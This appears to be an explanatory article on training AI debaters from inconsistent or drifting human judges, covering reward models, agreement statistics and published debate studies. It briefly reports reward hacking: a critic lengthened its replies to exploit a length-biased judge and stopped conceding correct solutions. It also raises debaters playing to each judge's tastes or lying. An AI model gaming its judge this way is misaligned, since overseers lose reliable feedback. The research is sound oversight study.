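# Inconsistent and drifting human judges as a learning target for AI debaters

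## How a debater learns from judges' verdicts

Debate is a method in AI safety research for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over a question, a judge picks the winner, and training makes the winner's kind of argument more likely in later debates. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method and described three levels of task difficulty. At the first level, a person can demonstrate what the system should do, for instance by labelling an image. At the second, a person cannot perform the task but can still judge the result, such as making a robot do a backflip through unfamiliar controls. At the third, a person cannot judge the result unaided, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. Debate is aimed at this third level, because an opponent who gains by finding the flaw has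 a reason to point it out.

People have to supply the verdicts, at least at the start, because nobody knows how to write the goal down. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) starts from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules, and adds that people with sound intuitions about a case may be unable to state the rule behind them. But people can judge cases one at a time, and if their judgements follow a single pattern, a learning system can learn it.

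### The game and its instruction

Both debaters receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict on who won. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge did not need to think of the passport, because the debaters had a strong incentive to bring it up. The scheme depends on the hope that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

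The 2018 proposal suggests this instruction for judges: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." It is less clear than the scoring rule in the board game Go, to which Irving and colleagues compare debate. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move was good, but can watch two champions finish the game and count the score, and anyone who counts correctly finds the same winner. Debate judges have no score to count and no rule for weighing truth against usefulness, so each judge must decide alone whether a modest claim that is certainly true beats an important claim that is probably true.

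Judges need more than a one-sentence instruction, and the 2018 paper adds several. Judges should reward a debater that admits ignorance, but only if it argues successfully that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise a debater could win every debate by saying that nobody can know. They should punish misleading statements once the opponent has exposed them, even if the original question then goes unanswered. They should also accept that a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of several arguments. Irving and colleagues suspected that judges would find this last instruction unintuitive, because a judge may still believe an emotionally convincing point after seeing the same debater mislead on another. The instruction also needs an exception for arguments that add up many weak pieces of evidence. In those cases, the debaters state how confident they are in each point, and an opponent can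 attack a weak point only if its defender overstated it.

These additions help, but they leave judges with new decisions to make, such as when ignorance is justified or how misleading a statement must be for a debater to lose the debate. A formal treatment of the game, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), notes that a designer may leave the implementation of some rules to a human judge. It also suggests treating the judge as a parameter of the game that determines the debaters' payoffs, among other things, which would mean that changing the judge changes the game. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately left the norms of debate open. In the agenda described in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the norms emerge as debaters learn what convinces the judge and the judge learns which norms lead to accurate decisions.

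A judge's standard is the rule that explains their verdicts, whether or not it is written down. The intended standard is the one the designers want the debater to learn. Two conscientious judges can read the same instruction and apply different standards. Suppose Alice makes a strong case with one small error, while Bob offers little of his own but exposes the error. One judge votes for Bob because he caught the flaw, and another votes for Alice because her information was still more useful. Irving and colleagues point out that real debaters will play well but not perfectly, and that their behaviour then "depends critically on the human judge and the instructions", in particular on how much the judge values a better argument compared with the exposure of flaws.

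### From verdict to reward

In each round of training, two debaters hold a debate and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters are usually two copies of one model with different prompts, which is called self-play. The training process converts the verdict into a number called the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, making statements that earned a high reward more probable and statements that earned a low reward less probable. The updated model plays the next debate.

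The judge usually stays fixed while the debaters are trained, as *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* explains in its account of recent training experiments. Training by definition encourages the debaters to persuade the judge, so it encourages honesty only to the extent that honesty is persuasive.

A judge's verdict can be turned directly into a reward. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one debater solve a mathematics problem and the other criticise the solution. A weaker AI model, acting as judge, then voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. Apart from penalties for bad formatting and excess length, each debater's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the debate runs, the researchers used the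 correct answers only to measure progress.

Other designs give the debater more information than a win or a loss. Anthropic's 2023 experiments rewarded the debater with the difference between a model judge's scores for the two answers, so a confident verdict had a larger effect on the debater's training than a hesitant one. The human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) gave probabilities, which let them express low confidence when a debate had taught them little, but even a probability doesn't show why a judge favored one answer.

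Human judges are slow and training needs many verdicts, so Irving and colleagues proposed using a model to predict the verdicts, now generally known as a reward model. People judge a sample of debates, and the reward model trains on the transcripts and verdicts until it can predict the verdict on a new transcript. It then scores most of the debates in the debaters' training. To test the reward model, one compares its verdict on a debate with a person's verdict on the same debate. This test is sound as long as it does not matter which person judges, because a single prediction cannot match two judges who disagree.

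Published training runs have so far relied heavily on model judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a model judge and reported a gain in accuracy, where an earlier attempt had found no significant gain. The 2026 experiments above also used a model judge. Studies with human judges usually don't train the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people but did not use them for training. There is therefore little direct evidence about what a debater learns from inconsistent people, and much of what researchers know about training on human choices comes from a related practice.

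### The same loop with two responses

That practice is preference labelling, the source of data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. A person, the labeller, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. This choice, called a preference label, corresponds to the judge's verdict, and the two responses correspond to the two debaters. Unlike in a debate, neither response contains criticism of the other, so the labeller must find the flaws alone.

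*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from the public dataset PRISM in which someone asks an AI system whether it knows who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, says that this was true at the model's last update, and recommends checking a recent source. The labeller preferred the second, perhaps because of the name, the caution or simply the length, but the label is the same whichever reason applied.

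The remaining steps are the same as in debate. Designers train a reward model on the labels, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant to score highly on the reward model. They normally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because an assistant that does so may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

To get from choices to scores, most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a quality score u and sets the probability that a labeller prefers response a to response b at

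P(a beats b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

If u(a) is 2 and u(b) is 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the probability that a wins is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the gap matters. With a gap of zero, a wins 50% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training starts from the recorded choices and searches for the scores that make them most probable. If 73 of 100 choices favour a, the best-fitting gap is about 1. The same formula applies to debates if a and b stand for the two debaters' cases.

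The formula allows for error, since the worse response sometimes wins, but it gives each response a single score for all labellers, so it can't account for labellers who want different things. Liu and colleagues note that this assumes all labellers share the same underlying preference mechanism. In practice, they add, labellers differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and a reward model that ignores these differences can be biased.

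### Where the judge and the date drop out

The assumption is built into the data format. In the standard formulation, each record contains only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. A company may well record the judge's identity and the date, but the reward model does not receive them. Anything that affects a verdict without reaching the reward model is hidden context, and these two are the clearest examples.

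Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 labels come in on a single pair of responses and 73 of them favour response a. This could happen in at least three ways.

- Every labeller wavers, and on any given day picks a with a probability of 73%. This is within-judge inconsistency.
- Of 100 labellers, 73 would always pick a and 27 would always pick b. This is between-judge disagreement.
- In January 45 of 50 labels favour a, and in June only 28 of 50 do, because the labellers' standard has moved. This is drift.

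The three-field records are identical in all three cases, and so is the fitted gap of about 1, which predicts 73%. That prediction is right only for the wavering labellers. When labellers disagree with each other, it is wrong for every one of them, and when judgments drift, it is too low for January and too high for June. More labels of the same kind would not correct these errors, because they would only make the estimate of 73% more precise.

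Averaging the votes in a debate hides whether the judges disagreed with each other or were each unsure. A reward of 0.75 could mean that six of eight judges were firmly for Alice, or that all eight leaned her way and two happened to vote against her.

Liu and colleagues describe a partial repair, proposed by statisticians, that gives each labeller a reliability number, β, which multiplies the gap in quality between two responses. With a gap of 1, a labeller whose β is 2 picks the better response about 88% of the time, and one whose β is 0.5 picks it about 62% of the time. This method requires the data to identify each labeller. It captures carelessness better than disagreement, because labellers with a positive β all still lean toward the same response. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that adjusts the assistant directly from the labels without a reward model, does not restore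 the missing fields either. It starts from the same three-field records and keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

### What the debater might learn

This loop makes a debater better at winning, but the debater will win by meeting the intended standard only if the judges' departures from that standard are scattered enough to cancel out over many debates. Irving and colleagues make a related point about ordinary supervised learning, where a model can improve on its training data only by removing unsystematic errors. Random errors by a judge cost the designers time and money, but when a whole panel errs in the same direction, the debater learns the error.

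The debater might instead learn an average of the judges' standards. If half the judges on a panel always vote for whoever exposes a flaw and the other half always vote for whoever makes the stronger positive case, a reward model trained on their combined verdicts would give each virtue half the credit, and the debater would learn to divide its effort accordingly. No judge on the panel holds that standard, and the designers may never have wanted it. Liu and colleagues consider it an open problem in their field whether to estimate an average, the preferences of a subgroup, those of each person, or some more robust combination.

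The debater might instead learn quirks, stable features of a judge's verdicts that depart from the intended standard. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic's replies grew longer until it won on almost all the problems, because the model judge favoured longer replies. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warned that debate could amplify a human judge's bias in the same way if the judge readily accepts statements that reinforce it. A panel of people would give a debater more quirks to learn, since one judge may favour length and another a confident tone. A debater that could tell the judges apart might learn to give each of them what they like.

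## What "the intended standard" means when judges disagree

A verdict counts as an error, or as the product of a quirk, only by comparison with some standard. While judges agree, designers can leave that standard vague. Once judges disagree, the designers have to say what they meant, and they could mean at least four things:

- the written instruction that they gave the judges
- the majority verdict, which is whatever most judges on a panel decide
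- the reflective verdict, which is what each judge would decide with full knowledge and unlimited time to think
- the ground truth, if the question has an answer that doesn't depend on any judge

Two invented cases show where these differ. In the first, two debaters argue about why a doctor leaves town in a short story that they have read and the judge has not. An answer key gives the doctor's reason, and one debater has to defend a different one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used questions of this kind. In the second, someone writes that their manager rejected their proposal in front of the whole team, and asks what to do. The judge must pick the more helpful of two responses, one that explains how managers usually make such decisions and one that offers sympathy.

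### The instruction, the answer key and the majority

A narrow instruction can settle the story case. Kenton and colleagues told their model judge to rule on whether the final answer was correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Under that rule, the debater whose answer matches the answer key should win. The 2018 instruction to reward "the most useful true thing" leaves more room for disagreement, since a debater can be wrong about the doctor's motive and still make more true and useful points. Neither instruction settles the advice case, because there is no final answer to check and the judges disagree about what is useful.

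Written instructions can also fail when the reward favours different behaviour. Kenton and colleagues prompted their critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, but rewarded it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A prompt that openly told it to attack produced the same behaviour. Instructions to judges, rather than debaters, have a similar limit, because they shape the debater's training only as far as judges follow them.

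Designers who have an answer key don't need debate, because they can train on the key directly, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out. Keys are still useful for testing, since experimenters who know the answer can count how often the true side wins before a judge who doesn't. *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives the same reason for using code and logic puzzles instead of research proposals, where nobody could tell whether the reward labels were right. Success in the story case is therefore evidence that judges can recover a known answer, but it doesn't establish what a correct verdict on the advice would be.

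Some factual questions have more than one defensible answer too. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. An answer key with only one of these years would mark some well-informed people wrong.

A majority verdict is convenient because it is available whenever people vote. In the story case, designers can check it against the key, and its accuracy depends on that of the individual judges. If three judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, under which majority voting improves accuracy when each judge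 is right more than half the time and reduces it when each is right less than half the time.

In the advice case, the majority verdict can't be checked against anything, and it may also hide how much support the losing response had. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark AI responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or unacceptable. Each prompt had three responses, judged by three participants. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants, so keeping only the top response would have discarded another with majority support.

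That figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted about 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, a given response would have won a majority 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses. The count shows that people often find several responses acceptable, though they can still prefer one of them. The claim that the discarded responses express distinct local or cultural viewpoints rests on the reasons participants wrote, not on the count.

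### What judges would decide on reflection

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell) takes the standard to be what people would say under better conditions. It notes that a person's direct answer may be wrong because they are biased, lack expertise, or cannot think through a problem as large as designing a city's transit system.

They add that what counts as correct may vary between communities. In a trust game, an investor gives money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. The correct choice may be to return at least half in one community and something else in another. To learn a community's standard, one would ask earlier players how much a trustee *should* return, rather than how much most trustees *do* return.

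They propose imagining these limitations removed. The judge has all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helps them avoid those biases. Alignment then means acting on the answers the judge would give under those conditions. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches after adjusting their general principles and their judgements on particular cases until the two fit together.

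In the story case, reflection and the answer key should nearly always agree. A judge who could read the whole story carefully would usually reach the key's answer, and if most careful readers rejected that answer, the designers would have reason to suspect the key. Reflection can also help with the advice. For example, a judge might change their vote after learning that people in this position seldom act on general explanations. But two judges could know everything relevant about the person and still disagree about whether comfort matters more than information.

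Irving and Askell question their own definition, calling it unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who rejects the picture of a person as a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. If he is right, removing a person's errors may not leave a settled set of values. Researchers also cannot observe a judge's fully reflective verdict. Debate is itself a proposed way of approximating that verdict, so they have no independent version of it to check a debate against.

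Irving and Askell also concede that disagreement would persist at reflective equilibrium, between individuals and between cultures. They mainly discuss aligning a system with one person's values, because they consider this hard enough already. With a panel, the definition yields one standard per judge, and the designers still have to decide what to do when those standards conflict. Irving and Askell suggest that an aligned system should recognise the disagreement and choose an action that is reasonable either way, or wait while people deliberate further. Waiting is not always possible, since a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve one way or the other at once, but they believe that for long-term safety, inaction is usually a safe fallback.

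A judge who has to name a winner has no such fallback. The nearest equivalent is a tie, which Irving and Askell would allow. Kenton and colleagues permitted draws in some preliminary runs, which did no better than training without a critic. But their mathematics problems had definite answers, so the result is weak evidence about draws between judges with different values.

### Four kinds of response behind a disagreement

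Whether more reflection would help depends on what caused the disagreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use survey research and psychology to sort labellers' responses into four types. Their examples come from a public dataset in which some people scored the same AI response to the same prompt more than once.

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to fill in the form. One labeller scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
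- A *constructed preference* is an opinion that the person puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. One labeller gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could look balanced or evasive.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure in the task or in how the person carried it out. An AI system merely repeated the prompt, and one labeller scored this at both 47 and 1, probably because they had not read it carefully on one occasion.
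- A *genuine preference* reflects the person's real values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled. One labeller gave 63 and 85 to a response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a different response to each type. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve how the question elicits constructed preferences, and address artifacts with a better task or better screening of labellers. They recommend using the labels as they stand only for genuine preferences, with methods that can represent more than one view. A majority vote treats all four types alike. If most of a panel has no opinion about two greetings, the panel still produces a majority verdict, and a reward model trained on it will learn it as a preference.

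Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between non-attitudes and constructed preferences is soft. In both, the same person scores the same thing differently, and the researchers tell the two apart by asking whether the content gave anyone a plausible basis for an opinion. They report that all the inconsistent scores on generic content were non-attitudes, but this follows largely from how they defined the two categories.

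The examples also concern single responses rather than debates. A debate should make non-attitudes rarer, because a judge who has read arguments on both sides has more to base an opinion on. But it could make constructed preferences more common if people build opinions from whatever is salient at the time, because the debaters choose what is salient.

### A consistent labeller with the wrong standard

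The examples above all involve someone who changed their score, but a labeller who scores consistently can also apply a standard that the designers never intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one labeller may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable.

Add a third response to the advice case, a draft email asking the manager for a meeting, and suppose the three labellers rank the responses like this:

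| Reads "helpful" as | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Explanation | Draft email | Sympathy |
| Emotionally supportive | Sympathy | Explanation | Draft email |
| Actionable | Draft email | Sympathy | Explanation |

Suppose also that the designers meant "actionable". The labeller who values information then gets two of the three pairs wrong by preferring the explanation to both alternatives. The labeller who values support also gets two pairs wrong. If both repeat the task a month later and give identical answers, their test-retest agreement is 100%, because that measure compares labellers only with their own earlier choices, not with the designers' standard.

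Majority voting does not settle the intended standard here, because every response loses to another. The panel prefers sympathy to the explanation, the draft email to sympathy, and the explanation to the draft email, each by two votes to one. The panel therefore has no best response, although each judge has a clear favorite.

Repeating questions is not enough to find this kind of disagreement. Researchers can interview labellers about how they understood the criterion, or test whether groups that otherwise answer alike diverge on particular items. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that the right response depends on why labellers disagree. If they have different values, it may make sense to train an assistant that adapts to each user. If they have read one word in three ways, the designers should rewrite the question. Differences in interpretation do not fit neatly into the four types, because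 the answers express genuine preferences about something the designers didn't ask about.

### Whether judges should simply rule for the truer side

Suppose the designers settle all this and every judge understands the question in the same way. The obvious rule is then to vote honestly for whichever side seems more likely to be right. *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020), a question posted on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that this rule may train debaters badly. The post presents the argument as thinking out loud and reports no experiment.

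Its example is a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and must decide the sum of a long list. The list 3, 5, 2, 7, 1, 4, 6, 9 adds up to 37. Early in training, both debaters are unskilled, and Alice says 38 while Bob says 40. Alice claims that the first four numbers make 17 and the last four make 21. Bob challenges the 21, and Alice splits it into 1 + 4 = 5 and 6 + 9 = 16. The judge can check 6 + 9 and sees that it is 15.

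Bob has done what the designers hope a debater will do. But an honest judge has to choose the total closer to the truth, and correcting Alice's error gives 37, which is nearer to her 38 than to Bob's 40. The judge may well vote for Alice. In general, a mistake by one weak debater is weak evidence that the other is right, so an honest judge often has no reason to reward the debater who caught it.

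The post describes a different problem that arises late in training. If Alice answers first, she can choose the best answer, and Bob has to defend a worse one. A judge who knows this will come to trust Alice and discount Bob's objections. The verdicts then do little to stop Alice from becoming careless or dishonest.

Other simple rules also have faults. If every unanswered claim counts as true, the debater who speaks last has an advantage. If the first debater to say something false loses, the best strategy is to say as little as possible, so Alice would do best to announce 38 and refuse to break it down.

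Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, replied that judges should rely on what the opponent chose not to challenge. When a claim goes unchallenged and time remains, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it. A debater who justifies a claim would then beat one who doesn't. False justifications may work at first, but opponents will learn to attack them. Under the rules in use at OpenAI at the end of 2019, a disagreement about a smaller claim became a shorter debate, and the judge ruled only on that claim. Alice would lose over 6 + 9 under those rules. Christiano also expected the conflict between the training rule and the judge's honest opinion to fade. If debate works, the better answer eventually wins every time, so a judge who believes that debate works can follow both.

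Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, defended honest judging. She proposed dealing with the weak early signal by first training the system on human debates or giving it other data about human behaviour. For the later problem, she described debates on yes-or-no questions in which each debater is assigned a side, so the judge cannot guess who is right from who spoke first. abramdemski agreed that assigned sides greatly reduced the objection, but relayed a concern that many questions have no clean yes-or-no answer. Kosoy's format would easily fit the story case but not the advice case.

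Later experiments give each side some support. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debaters were trained to defend assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions. The training signal did not use the answer key, so a judge's opinion about which answer is right can teach debaters something useful.

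Kenton and colleagues had a problem similar to the one with Alice's sum. Their judge ruled on the final answer, so finding a flaw in the solution was not enough to decide the verdict, and the judge might have to solve the problem itself. In a separate test, they used the known answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when trained to do so directly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its feedback too noisy.

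### The best judge and the best teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about reward models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They distinguish a reward model's accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, from the variance of its scores over the responses that the model in training is likely to give. They prove that, with other factors held constant, the time needed to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Training is therefore slow when the likely responses all get nearly the same score, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

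Suppose a debater currently produces weak, fair and decent arguments equally often, and a complete proof practically never. One judge ranks all four correctly, scoring them at 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.99, but the variance over the three common arguments is only about 0.00007. A second judge gives credit for each exposed error and scores them at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7. This wrongly puts the decent argument above the proof, but the variance over the common arguments is 0.06, about 900 times as large. The minimum training time is therefore nearly ten times as long with the first judge.

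Razin and colleagues also prove, for a simplified kind of model, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a much less accurate one. Their experiments, on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, also show that variance affects training speed. The theorems are about reward models in preference training, so applying them to debate judges is an analogy. They also assume one true reward for everyone, and disagreement within a panel is a reason to doubt that assumption. Inaccuracy can also do harm, because once the debater can produce proofs, the judge who rewards exposed errors would teach it to prefer something worse than a proof.

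The standard that trains a debater best may differ from the one that decides a single case best, so designers may need to write down both. Kenton and colleagues partly separate the two. At deployment they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie, as long as the solver learns to give better answers.

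If the designers don't tell human judges which of the two standards to apply, the judges may disagree over Alice's 38 and Bob's 40 even when they all believe the true sum is 37.

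## How much judges disagree with one another

Researchers measure disagreement between judges by giving the same cases to two or more people and counting how often their verdicts match. The share of matching verdicts is the *raw agreement*. Two judges who voted without reading anything would still match on many cases, so researchers often report a second figure that corrects for chance.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

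Suppose two judges read the same 200 debates between Alice and Bob. Each votes for Alice 120 times, and they give the same verdict on 150 debates, so their raw agreement is 75%.

If they had guessed instead, each still picking Alice 60% of the time, both would have picked Alice in 36% of debates (0.6 × 0.6) and both would have picked Bob in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). They would have agreed on 52% of debates by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, compares the two figures:

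kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Kappa depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. If both judges voted for Alice 80% of the time and still agreed on 75% of debates, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.22. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI systems apply a user's known preferences in the right situations, reports an extreme case in which two labellers gave the same answer on a quality check 97.75% of the time, yet kappa was −0.010. Nearly every item got the same label, so guessing at the same rates would have produced 97.77% agreement. Numbers like these arise if, out of 400 items, one labeller rejects three and the other rejects six different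 ones.

Debate experiments mostly avoid this problem by randomising which debater defends the correct answer. Neither side then wins much more than half the time, so chance agreement stays near 50% and kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement minus one. Small samples are a more common problem. With 200 debates, a 95% confidence interval around 75% agreement runs from about 69% to 81%. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, recommends reporting confidence intervals and how common each label is.

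### Judges who have not read the story

Two studies with human judges collected enough verdicts to show how much individual judges differ. Both took all their questions from the science-fiction stories in QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Only the debaters can read the story, as in the earlier example of the doctor, so the debates are *information-asymmetric*. The debaters can show the judge short quotes, which the software checks against the story.

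In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people did the debating as well as the judging. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served in both roles. Judges could question the debaters, stated a probability for each answer on every turn, and decided when to stop. Their score was

log2(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% scored −1. One who continued twice and reached 90% on the correct answer scored about −0.25, and one who continued twice and gave the correct answer only 5% scored about −4.4. Under this rule, judges get the best average score by reporting what they actually believe.

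Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people. They were right in 74% of the 96 sessions of *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the adviser. When the language model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, which is not a significant difference.

A well-calibrated judge who claims 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. To check the judges' calibration, the researchers sorted the final verdicts into bands of stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. Judges in human debates who claimed at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. These figures pool all the judges, so they can hide differences between them. If one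 judge is right 70% of the time when claiming 80% confidence and another is right 90% of the time, their pooled verdicts can look perfectly calibrated.

Probabilities also show that counting matching verdicts is a crude measure of agreement. Two judges who give Alice 55% and 95% count as agreeing, while two who give her 55% and 45% count as disagreeing, even though their beliefs are much closer.

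Individual judges differed considerably in accuracy. The two best judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this is luck. If those two judged 18 debates each, a judge of average accuracy would have had about a 4% chance of a perfect record. With several judges in the study, one such record would not be very surprising, but two are harder to explain by chance.

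Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and recruited 30 people to judge. The judges spent a week practising on easier questions and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged 24 hard questions without seeing the answers. Khan and colleagues removed the quarter of judges who agreed least with the panel's consensus, and those whose written explanations they had rated low quality. The remaining 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in the main test, in which copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

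The judges' accuracy and calibration varied less in debate than in consultancy. Khan and colleagues trace the difference to consultancies in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer, which some judges handled much better than others. Consultancies with a correct adviser looked similar to debates. Differences in how well judges ask questions may explain this, since in 74% of mistaken consultancy verdicts the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce that evidence, so the verdict depends less on the judge's questioning.

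Part of the difference is sampling error, which would make judges look more varied in consultancy even if they were all equally good. Each judge gave about 45 verdicts, roughly half of them on debates. With so few, the measured accuracy of a judge whose true accuracy is 88% will typically be off by about 7 points, and that of a judge whose true accuracy is 78% by about 9.

### Why these panels understate disagreement

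Khan and colleagues removed judges partly for disagreeing with the others, so the spread in their panel underestimates how much unselected judges would differ, at least to the extent that a judge's habits carry over to new questions. They avoided filtering on accuracy because debate is meant for questions without an answer key. When they checked the key afterwards, ranking the judges by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement with the consensus. The filter therefore seems to have removed mostly weaker judges, but anyone who trains a debater on an unselected panel should expect more variation.

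The choice of questions also reduced disagreement. Both studies kept a question only if all the earlier readers with unlimited time had chosen the correct answer, and Khan and colleagues also required those readers to call it unambiguous. This filter removed most questions on which well-informed readers would disagree, though the judges could still disagree about what happened in a story they had not read. So neither study shows how much judges would differ over advice about a difficult manager.

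Even these questions did not always have a clear answer. After each debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters rated how correct the official answer was. They called it completely arguable 10% of the time and incorrect about 3% of the time. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that even a judge with full access to the story would agree with the official answer only about 92.5% of the time.

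Feedback probably brought the judges closer together too. In the same study, participants learned the official answer after every debate. The researchers told judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. They did not tell judges to punish lies, but the judges came to rule strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, with some leniency for honest mistakes. In Khan and colleagues' study, 81% of the 16 judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotes. Judges can therefore come to share a standard that nobody has fully written down, at least when the questions have answers and the judges get some feedback.

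These studies do not show how often judges agree on the same debate. Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for each judge, so two judges with the same question read different arguments. In the study with human debaters, the judge asked questions and chose when to end the debate, so a different judge would have produced a different debate.

The accuracy figures limit how often two judges can agree on a question. When there are only two answers, two judges agree if they are both right or both wrong. If each is right 84% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree 0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16 = 73% of the time. If their mistakes never fall on the same question, agreement drops to 68%, and if they always do, it rises to 100%. For judges who are right 88% of the time, the figures are 79%, 76% and 100%.

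Two people reading the same transcript probably agree more often than they would if their mistakes were independent, because a debater's mistake can mislead them both. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotes, which would mislead most readers in the same direction. Lapses by individual judges were less common. The judge had misread something or missed key evidence in 25% of these debates, and had simply entered the wrong answer in 4%.

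Model judges can disagree about the same transcripts. Khan and colleagues had three models judge the same debates between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, in which each debater picked its most persuasive argument from several drafts. The weaker debater won 18% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 25% when Claude 2.1 judged and 30% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. The two GPT judges must have reached different verdicts in at least 12% of the debates. They could have differed far more often, because opposite disagreements cancel out in a win rate. All three models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current model judges.

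### Ratings of debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, collected for a 2021 paper on IBM's Project Debater, a system built to debate against people. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automatic systems produced the rest. Fifteen labellers read each speech and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

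Ordinary kappa works poorly for rating scales because it treats 4 versus 5 as the same level of disagreement as 1 versus 5. Sternlicht and colleagues therefore used weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement. They calculated it for every pair of labellers who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, then averaged over the pairs. They warn that the result is noisy because even these pairs shared few speeches.

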